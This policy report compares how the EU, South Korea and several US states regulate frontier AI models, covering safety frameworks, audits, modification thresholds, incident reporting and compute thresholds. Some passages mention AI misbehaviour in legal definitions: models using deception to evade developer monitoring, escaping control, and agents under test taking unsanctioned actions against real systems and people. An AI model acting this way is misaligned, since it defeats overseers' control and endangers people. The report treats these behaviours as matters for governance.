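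Another commitment covers who is responsible for managing risk inside the company. One executive must oversee risk management without also running research or product development, and a board committee or similar body supervises the work. Companies seem to have found this part unclear. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) concentrates on the measure that assigns these roles because "the need for clarification is greatest here", and provides a checklist.

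Developers can skip outside evaluation and publication for models that add no new danger. This applies if a model scores no higher than an accepted "safe reference model" on suitable benchmarks and the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. The exemption should save companies behind the frontier a lot of work, but it does little for the leaders, whose new models usually beat their old ones.

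### What signing the Code does

Most of the leading Western developers had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies can join later, so anyone relying on a company's status should check the Commission's current list.

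A company has the same duties under the Act whether or not it signs the Code. Article 55 covers Meta's top-tier models just as it covers OpenAI's. A signatory can point to the Code to show compliance, while a company that has not signed must show that its own methods are adequate.

Even for developers who sign the Code, its opening objectives state that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission could in principle accept that a developer had kept every commitment and still find a breach of Article 55. That seems unlikely unless something has gone badly wrong, because the Commission would be faulting a company for following a document it had endorsed. A formal European standard would offer more protection once one exists, because the Act presumes that a developer who meets such a standard complies with the duties it covers.

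Until this year, the Commission could approve a code and "give it a general validity within the Union", according to the earlier wording of Article 56 reproduced on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website. This would probably have extended the Code's effect to companies that had not signed it. The European Union's 2026 amendments removed this power, and with it one source of pressure on companies like Meta. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish the result. It also keeps a separate power to write common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

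### South Korea: a programme filed with the ministry

Korea's duties resemble the EU's in outline, but they are less detailed and there is no code to sign. Andrew Eichen summarises them in an article for the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, drawing on the decree and the science ministry's guidelines. A covered developer must set up a risk management programme covering the AI's whole life and a system for responding to safety incidents. It must send documentation of both to the ministry within three months of determining that the AI meets the criteria.

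The programme must identify risks, using past incidents and red-team testing (where testers play the attacker), then assess and reduce them. Risk assessors must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. They update the assessment every quarter and repeat it after each mitigation to confirm that it worked. More serious risks need approval from higher up in the company.

The guidelines call for quarterly updates, while California requires only a yearly review of safety frameworks, but the guidelines are not binding. Eichen lists no duty for frontier developers to publish their plans or involve outsiders, so the ministry may be the only body that sees the documents. This is mostly theoretical for now, because in January the ministry considered no model to be covered.

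### The US states: publish a plan and follow it

A large frontier developer's safety framework must cover ten matters in detail, including how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The New York State Senate's text is almost the same as California's here, and Illinois follows their template.

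The statutes do not prescribe how strict a developer's framework must be. A company that tests lightly and describes that testing accurately has probably complied, though someone could argue that the description is too thin. But the developer must also "comply with" the framework it has published, and a California developer that breaks its own framework can face civil penalties, as the law firm Freshfields notes. Because this requirement makes voluntary promises enforceable, a cautious lawyer will advise a client to promise less. Publication also creates pressure to promise more, because researchers, journalists and customers can compare companies' plans.

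According to New York's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all published consistent information. Requiring a framework therefore adds little to what the leading companies already do. The law matters most for a company that would otherwise publish nothing, or that wants to drop a commitment without telling anyone.

In the short transparency report for each new frontier model, a large developer also summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

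Every three months, large developers in California and New York send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Rules that depend on release miss this use, and a company may use its strongest model for months before selling access to it. A California developer can choose a different reasonable schedule, but a New York developer needs the agreement of the new office that runs the law.

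New York also has something close to a registration system. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which names its owners and contacts and which it must renew at least every two years. Large developers also share the cost of running the office. Illinois charges fees and assessments too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

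New York does less to protect whistleblowers than California or Illinois. California protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. This part of the statute does not protect an engineer on another team who notices the same problem, though other employment laws may. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois also has confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections. New York's original bill had such protections, but the final act does not. CSIS calls this a missed opportunity, because the measure is cheap and safety researchers widely regard it as effective.

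The EU relies on its general Whistleblower Directive, which has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The Code mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

### How much the regimes really agree

CSIS compared nine frameworks provision by provision, as they stood in June 2026. Six are US state bills: SB 53, its vetoed predecessor SB 1047, RAISE, the Illinois act, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the safety and security chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies signed in May 2024, and the developer Anthropic's proposal for legislators.

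All nine frameworks require developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models, and mitigate those risks. CSIS calls these four measures an "emerging global baseline". Every framework except Anthropic's also requires security measures.

The agreement is real but narrower than that phrase suggests. Only three of the nine are enacted statutes, all American, and two of those are modelled on the third. The comparison leaves out South Korea, where Eichen's account includes no duty to publish. The EU qualifies through its voluntary Code, which makes publication conditional, because the AI Act does not name a safety framework. A legislator could fairly conclude that developers and governments on both sides of the Atlantic now accept safety frameworks as normal, but the case for publishing them rests mainly on American practice.

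CSIS finds less agreement on what to regulate. The frameworks set different compute thresholds and bind different parties. SB 53 and RAISE cover only developers, while the Illinois and Michigan texts also bind outside evaluators. All the US bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes by models acting with little human control, and most also cover loss of control. The EU also covers manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and it counts smaller harms as serious incidents.

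Legislators have also dropped some proposed duties. No later bill revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement. An earlier version of RAISE would have forbidden developers to deploy models that posed too high a risk, but New York removed that ban. CSIS thinks the final text of SB 53 may have locked in the lighter approach, since the bills in New York and Massachusetts moved towards it soon afterwards.

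### The dispute over outside evaluation

California's legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to include a duty to hire outside auditors, then removed the duty before the final vote. New York's first version of RAISE had a similar duty, which was dropped after fierce opposition. Both states now require large developers only to disclose how they use third parties, so a company that uses none can presumably comply by saying so.

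Illinois kept the requirement that large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. It applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors need proven expertise in the safety of frontier models and must have no financial conflicts of interest. They also see unredacted versions of what the company published, according to Wilson Sonsini. The auditor's report covers whether the company substantially complied and how good its internal controls are. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted version of the report, and sends both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

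The EU's position is in between. The Act allows a developer to evaluate its own model. The Code asks signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well, unless the model qualifies for the shortcut or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. A developer that found nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories must also give some independent researchers free access to their most capable released models. Signatories may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

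An evaluator under the EU Code tests what the model can do, while an Illinois auditor examines whether the company did what the law and its own framework require. Much of the debate conflates these two kinds of outside check. A developer could pass the Illinois audit with a poor framework that it followed faithfully, and its model might still be dangerous. An evaluator could also find nothing alarming in a model whose developer had ignored half of its published plan.

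Supporters of outside checks argue mainly that developers have a conflict of interest. Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, says companies should not "grade their own homework". A developer that finds a serious danger may have to delay a product, so it has a reason not to look very hard. CSIS cites some evidence that this is a problem in practice. In a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The index dates from before any of these laws applied to developers, and it measures what companies reported, which may be less than what they did. The California report that Governor Newsom commissioned also favoured third-party evaluation.

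Industry's main objection in Europe was that the Code demanded more than the Act, which never made outside evaluation compulsory. The Act's text gave this argument some support, and the exceptions in the final Code look like a response to it. The objection does not apply in Illinois, where the legislature put the audit in the statute.

There may also be too few good evaluators, a possibility the Code allows for by making an exception when a search for one fails. CSIS adds that Illinois and Michigan put duties on evaluators, who could face penalties for mistakes. Many evaluators are small groups of independent researchers, and some may decide that the work is not worth the risk. That would leave more of the market to large audit firms, which can afford the liability but may know less about AI. Each person who can see unredacted safety documents or use a model without its safeguards also adds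 to the risk of a leak.

These are good reasons to limit who may audit and to give the field time to grow, and Illinois has done some of both with its expertise rule and its 2028 start. They are weaker reasons for having no outside check at all. The California and New York laws centre on a company's compliance with its own framework, yet outsiders see only a redacted plan and the company's summary of how it was applied. An auditor with the full documents could spot a failure to follow the framework that the public would miss.

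No Illinois audit is due before 2028, so it is not yet known whether the audits will be rigorous. The developer chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient, even without a formal conflict of interest. One alternative is for government to license the auditors. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a draft federal bill would do this and that Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

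## Deciding whether a later change or an incident counts

Developers keep changing a covered model after release, and other companies change it too. The laws therefore need further materiality tests to determine which changes and harms create new duties. Most of these tests are vaguer than the compute thresholds, and developers usually apply them to themselves.

### When another company changes the model

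The European Commission treats a downstream modifier (a company that retrains or alters someone else's model) as the developer of a new model if the change significantly affects the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a change that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes this as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment. The Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold.

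For modifiers who do not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives a fallback threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website lists these fallback figures as if they were the main rule, which would give many modifiers the wrong answer.

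For the smaller model in the earlier example, trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The model has 200 billion active parameters, so anyone modifying it would have to train it on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. That would take about 3.4 million chip-hours, or nearly five months on 1,000 H100s. A company adapting a model to answer insurance questions will use far less compute.

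If the modifier could not estimate the original compute, its line would drop to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The gap is much wider for the larger model, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The modifier's line is 4 × 10^25 FLOP if it knows or can estimate that figure, and twelve times lower, at 3.3 × 10^24, if it cannot. A modifier therefore benefits from estimating the original compute.

Above the line, the modifier's duties depend on the original model. If it is an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier has to document only its own changes and the data it added. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model takes on every top-tier duty, including notifying the Commission. It can therefore go from no duties at 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP to all of them at 6.1 × 10^24.

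Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the one-third threshold never applies to the original developer, because all its versions from one pre-training run count as a single model. The European Commission defines a model this broadly partly because techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to distinguish one model from another.

South Korea has a list instead of a single line. According to Eichen, a downstream company may take over the developer's duties if it makes a substantial modification. His examples are:

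- "retaining" at least a third of the parameters
- fine-tuning that changes the system's scope or risk profile
- changing the architecture
- integrating the system with a high-impact AI
- changing the deployment environment in a way that expands the system's use

"Retaining" is probably a misprint for "retraining". Almost every fine-tuned model retains far more than a third of its original parameters, so the printed version would cover nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model and make the other examples nearly redundant. A company that depends on this item should check the Korean guideline. Even with the correction, the Korean third refers to parameters, while the EU's refers to training compute. Retraining a third of the parameters on a small dataset might take very little compute, while training all of them on trillions of tokens takes a great deal.

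The guidelines are not binding. The science ministry's draft notice would be, but it is less specific. Under the draft, a company whose "substantial change" to an AI brings it within Article 32 has all the duties in that article. BSA objects that the draft never defines "substantial change", and also objects to how it assigns the duties. A company that fine-tunes a model from just below the threshold to above it would have to assess risks from the original training, although it may never have seen the training data or test results. The original developer would have no Article 32 duties, because its model was below the threshold. BSA wants the modifier's duties limited to the risks that its own changes create. That seems fair to the modifier, but it would leave nobody responsible for the rest of the model.

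The US statutes have no separate rule for those who modify a model. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications together, so one could read it to mean that anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model has trained one. The legislature probably did not intend this. The vetoed SB 1047 had explicit thresholds for fine-tuning, but SB 53 has none.

### A cheap change that removes the safeguards

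Someone could download the smaller model's weights and train it on 10 million tokens of examples in which it answers requests it would normally refuse. This would take about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or seven chip-hours, and the EU's threshold is 500,000 times higher.

The modified model might help with a weapon when the original would not. That could be a significant change in systemic risk under the Commission's test. Because the one-third line is only indicative, the Commission could in principle treat the modifier as a developer, though its FAQ suggests it wouldn't. In Korea, the change fits Eichen's second example because it alters the risk profile, so the modifier could have duties if the model is covered. In California, the answer depends on the unlikely reading of SB 53 above.

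There are still decent reasons for a compute threshold. A company can work out in advance whether it will be covered, and thousands of small firms that adapt models don't need to hire a lawyer. The original developer also knows far more about the model than those firms do. It must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout the model's life, and if it releases the weights, it can foresee that somebody will remove the safeguards. Someone who removes them to build a weapon will not notify the Commission, whatever the threshold.

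But compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. It is a tolerable proxy for capability when a developer trains a model from scratch, but removing a refusal adds no capability and only gives users access to what the model could already do. A relative threshold also becomes more permissive as the original model gets bigger. A company can use almost 4 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the larger model without crossing the threshold, nearly four times the amount that would put a new model in the EU's top tier.

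A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide who must repeat the assessment of a model's capabilities, but it is poor at identifying modifications that make a model easier to misuse. Legislators who want to cover those modifications need a second test, such as whether someone knowingly removed safeguards from a top-tier model and distributed the result. Korea's "risk profile" example is a step toward such a test, but a company would struggle to tell from those two words whether a routine fine-tune counts.

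### When the developer has to update its own paperwork

In the EU, a developer's changes to its own model do not create a new model, but they can make the model's technical documentation out of date. The European Commission expects developers to keep this documentation current and to assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

The EU Code of Practice is more specific. A signatory reviews its safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works or isn't being followed. It must update a model report when something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as further training, new tools, more computing power while the model answers, or a serious incident involving a similar model. If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish updating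 the report before the changed version reaches the market. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Including tools and computing power matters because a model can become much more capable without further training. A developer might connect it to a laboratory's equipment or let it work on a problem for a day instead of a minute. Neither change would count toward a threshold based on training compute.

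In Korea, developers must file again with the ministry within one month if a modification increases risk or they discover new risks, according to Eichen. California has a 30-day rule for framework changes and also requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model, but SB 53 doesn't define that phrase. Each company therefore has to decide for itself which of its frequent small updates are substantial, and it has an obvious incentive to count few of them, since each one that counts requires a new report.

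### What counts as serious harm

The laws use one definition of harm to determine which risks a developer must look for in advance, and another to determine which events it must report afterwards.

California's definition for the first purpose is "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The California State Assembly analysis shortens this to 50 deaths or $1 billion, leaving out serious injuries. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

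- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- it evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53 excludes harm from information that was already public in substantially similar form, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The last exclusion could be hard to apply when the model is one part of a larger automated system.

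The EU's definition of systemic risk is much broader. It includes major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content, with no minimum number of victims. Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) wanted something closer to this in California, complaining that "catastrophic risk" leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental harm. The narrower definition is easier to apply because a developer can at least argue about whether 50 people might be hurt, while it is much less clear how to measure damage to democracy.

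For reporting, the EU defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to at least one death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that this definition leaves out many harms that are serious by common-sense standards.

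California requires reports of a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

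The first and third can involve a single injured person, far below the 50 in the definition of catastrophic risk. Only the fourth requires no harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the wording of that clause can therefore decide whether an event is reportable before anyone is hurt. New York's final text uses the same definition of an incident. An earlier version tied incidents to death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage.

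Korea's definition of an incident is the loosest. Eichen gives examples that range from loss of control to harmful outputs and accidental exposure of personal information. Under the draft notice, an incident occurs when a risk to life, physical safety or fundamental rights materialises, or when there is serious harm to public safety. BSA notes that fundamental rights in the Korean constitution include equality, privacy, free expression and property, so even an inaccurate answer might qualify. It adds that because an incident is a risk that has materialised, a company that identifies fewer risks in its assessment might have fewer incidents to report.

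### How quickly a developer must report

| Regime | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| EU, under the Code | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents | At least every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| South Korea, under the draft notice | 24 hours | First response within 7 days of the first report; outcome within 15 days of it |
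| California | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | None apparent |

California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. Illinois also requires incident reports, but its deadline may match neither state's, so a company should check the act itself.

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The Article 73 deadlines, which BSA cites as the EU's, apply to high-risk systems. The Code sets similar deadlines for models and adds the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. A company that has not signed the Code has only the Act's phrase to follow, but would be unwise to take longer than the Code allows.

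An incident report in California can be very short. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, calls for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from public records requests, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, and the state's emergency office publishes only an anonymised annual summary.

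BSA thinks Korea's 24-hour deadline is too short compared with those in the EU and California. This is not very convincing, since the first report only has to tell the ministry that an incident has occurred, and EU cybersecurity law already requires companies in critical sectors to give an early warning within 24 hours. BSA's stronger objection is that the draft does not specify whether the 24 hours run from the first suspicion, a reasonable belief or confirmation. An investigation can take days to get from one to the next. The final report is also demanding, because within about two weeks the company must identify the cause, measure the damage and plan how to prevent a repeat.

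### One theft under each regime

The larger model from the earlier example meets all three of Korea's conditions, and its developer has revenue of $2 billion and has signed the EU Code. On 1 March 2027 the developer discovers that intruders have copied the model's weights. No one is known to have been hurt.

Under the Code, the developer must report the breach by 6 March. In California and New York it has nothing to report, because stolen weights count only if someone dies or is injured. (BSA's summary of SB 53 adds property damage, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* quotes the clause without it.) The answer is less certain in Korea, where the theft alone is probably not yet a risk that has materialised, but it is a newly discovered risk, so the developer would have to update its filing within a month.

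On 20 March the thieves use their copy to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer learns of the connection on 22 March. It now has to report in all four places:

- South Korea by 23 March, with further reports by 30 March and 7 April
- New York by 25 March
- the EU by 1 April, or by 24 March if the attack also caused serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
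- California by 6 April, or within 24 hours if other patients are in imminent danger

California would thus hear about the theft up to five weeks after the developer discovered it, and only because someone had died.

Now suppose the thieves use the model to defraud 50,000 people of $1,000 each instead of attacking a hospital. The total is $50 million, a twentieth of California's property threshold, and nobody is physically hurt, so the developer has nothing to report in California or New York. The EU has already received a report of the theft, but it is unclear whether thousands of modest losses add up to "serious harm to property". Korea's draft probably covers the fraud, because property is a constitutional right.

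### Near misses and small incidents that add up

The theft and the fraud illustrate two gaps that Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in the European and Californian rules in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. To work out when an AI incident should prompt an international response, they compared the AI Act, the Code and SB 53 with reporting systems in fields such as public health, aviation and nuclear safety. They derived eight criteria and tested them on ten documented incidents and some invented variations.

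The EU and California categorize harms differently. EU law has no separate category for catastrophic risk, and a critical safety incident in California may count in the EU as a serious incident, a systemic risk, or both. A company therefore can't use one internal trigger everywhere and has to check each event against each definition, possibly within a day.

Neither regime has a general duty to report near misses. The Code calls for information about them only in the four-weekly updates or final report on a serious incident. Otherwise a near miss reaches the AI Office only if the developer considers it important enough to revise its framework or model report. Gomez and colleagues observe that this leaves the decision to the party with the strongest commercial reason to call the near miss immaterial. The omission matters in practice because AI agents under test have already taken unsanctioned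 actions against real systems and people, as the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers disclosed in July 2026 (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

There is also no rule for adding up related incidents that are too small to report individually. As Gomez and colleagues recommend, a legislator could require incidents to be counted together if they occur within a set period and share a cause, such as the same model, similar behaviour in several models, or the same attacker. The researchers think the present rules are especially likely to miss large-scale manipulation and psychological harm, which tend to show up only as a pattern across incidents.

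Ten incidents chosen to cover a range of types cannot show how often the rules would fail. But the gaps are visible in the wording of the laws, so the finding does not depend much on the sample. Schwab and colleagues looked at twenty jurisdictions, including the EU and South Korea, and found none that requires anyone to report a harm visible only across several models or deployments. This is useful support but not fully independent, since both papers cover the EU and Schwab and Caio Machado worked on both.

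The objection that wider reporting would overwhelm regulators is a good one against a duty to report every near miss, but much weaker against a short list of rare events that developers must always report, whether or not anyone has been hurt. BSA raises the objection about Korea, where it fears that reports of trivial errors would bury the ones that matter. Gomez and colleagues suggest three events for such a list: theft of the weights of a model that could substantially help attackers, expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, and a model's escape from its developer's control. The World Health Organization's rules already work like this. Countries must report any case of smallpox or any of three other diseases within 24 hours, and they don't have to confirm the cause of an outbreak first.

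Adding up small incidents is harder, because each developer sees only its own models. A regulator would need comparable reports from all of them, and even that might not be enough. Gomez and colleagues cite a disinformation campaign, linked to Russian military intelligence, that left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found it.

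## Setting the threshold and keeping it current

Lawmakers can use a threshold to find the most advanced models, so that a small regulator can study whatever is new. They can also use one to cover every model with some dangerous ability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, explains that these aims require a compute threshold to move in opposite directions over time. A threshold meant to find the most advanced models has to rise because developers put more compute into their largest models each year, while one meant to mark a fixed level of ability has to fall as more efficient training methods reach that level with less compute.

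The study estimates that frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5 times a year, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, agreed in December 2023, would have to rise to about 9 × 10^26 by December 2026 to stay the same distance behind the leading models. If the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a threshold that tracked that ability would drop to 3.7 × 10^23 over the same period. The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,500, so technical advisers can't settle the number until someone has decided whether it should track the leading models or a given ability.

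The EU aims to regulate the leading models, since its top tier is for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. California's aim is less clear. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by fixed amounts of harm, which suits regulating any model that is dangerous enough, whether or not it is among the most advanced, but its threshold of 10^26 operations mostly captures the leading models.

### Counting the models above each line

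In an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) reported that only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially passed 10^25 FLOP as of July 2024. They thought a handful of others probably had too. By June 2025 Epoch AI had listed 33 models above that level and could not rule out another 22. Two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), were estimated to be above 10^26.

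The total of 33 is uncertain. Only nine of the estimates have Epoch's "high-precision" label. Eight models have no compute estimate, and Epoch included them because they perform well and their developers own enough chips. Epoch estimated the compute of several others from their benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. Six models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so a small error could change whether they count.

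The number of models above the threshold depends on how they are counted. CSIS counted about 18 models above 10^25 for May 2026, fewer than Epoch had found eleven months earlier. A model's training compute never goes down, so CSIS probably left out more of the uncertain cases. Epoch treats all the versions built on one training run as a single model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once. A regulator that counted each release would get a much higher number. The definition of "frontier" has also changed. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* applied the term to models that were among the ten largest at release, and Epoch AI has since cut that to five.

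Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass each threshold by 2028. They assumed that the total compute available for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, a weighted average of two earlier estimates (3.4 and 6.3). They also assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of the total. Because the largest model's share was hard to predict, they varied it between 5% and 50% and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

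| By the end of | Above 10^25: median (90% range) | Above 10^26: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The simulation reproduced the real counts for 2020 to 2023 within its ranges, which supports it, but Kumar and Manning had fitted it to data from those same years, which weakens that support. Their dataset also leaves out less notable models, so their medians are more likely too low than too high.

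So far, fewer models are known to exceed 10^26 than were forecast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027, and ten even in its conservative scenario. CSIS found three in May 2026, the bottom of the range forecast for five months earlier. The forecast looks better at 10^25, though the comparison is rough because Epoch's list stops in mid-2025. About two models a month passed that threshold in 2024, and at that pace the list would reach 69 by the end of 2026, close to the forecast's median of 77.

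Most of the shortfall at 10^26 is probably due to missing information. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at 50% utilisation, or $110 million at $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Such a run would be about 1% of that, so it would be surprising if only three models had passed the threshold. Some of the shortfall could still be real. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch's finding that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, whereas earlier GPT releases had each been far larger than the one before.

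South Korea said in January 2026 that no existing model met its test. If it was referring to the test's compute threshold of 10^26, the statement seems inconsistent with Epoch's estimates, which already put Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 above that level. The science ministry may have doubted the estimates or meant one of the test's other conditions, so the statement is poor evidence about how many models had passed 10^26.

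### How good a proxy compute has been

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute was the most suitable measure for an initial filter, an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Compute is known early and tracks capability. Erben and colleagues add that it also tracks cost, so duties that depend on it fall on well-funded companies.

Developers can easily measure training compute. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, applies both of the EU's methods and gets 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest one. Even if every chip had run at its theoretical peak throughout, the total would be 7.1 × 10^23, a fourteenth of the EU threshold, so the model stays below the top tier whatever utilisation is assumed. Precision isn't much of a problem for large models either. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the shortcut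 formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

Training compute is harder for anyone other than the developer to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that existing thresholds all rely on figures that developers report. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for an estimate by each method and investigate any model that performs unusually well for its stated compute.

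Sara Hooker made the opposing case in 2024. As *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises it, the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, more compute does not always mean more risk, and much depends on how people use a model after training. Ansari also lists four ways to get around a threshold, taken from a paper by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model runs. Distillation is a fifth, since the parent model's training doesn't count towards the smaller model's total. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects on legal grounds that single-number thresholds depart from the AI Act's original technology-neutral design.

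Of these, compute spent at run time is the hardest for the current laws to handle. The smaller model in the earlier examples, with 200 billion active parameters and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training, could write a billion tokens of reasoning on one hard problem using about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. That is less than a forty-thousandth of its training compute, and it doesn't count toward any threshold. Ansari gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. The figures are illustrative, but using more compute at run time does reduce the training compute needed for a given ability.

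Evidence from 2026 makes this objection stronger than when Hooker wrote. Epoch AI estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents. These are the costs of running models, and they fall partly because of better chips and competition, so they don't directly measure training efficiency. But they mean that someone with a fixed budget can buy far more run-time reasoning each year.

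The evidence on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is more mixed. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had put the gap since January at about four months, using its index of general capability, and in October Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. The best-funded developers still reach new capabilities first, so a threshold that identifies them gives some warning, but now only months of it. It is also unclear how much compute the open-weight models used, and a model three months behind could still be well above 10^25.

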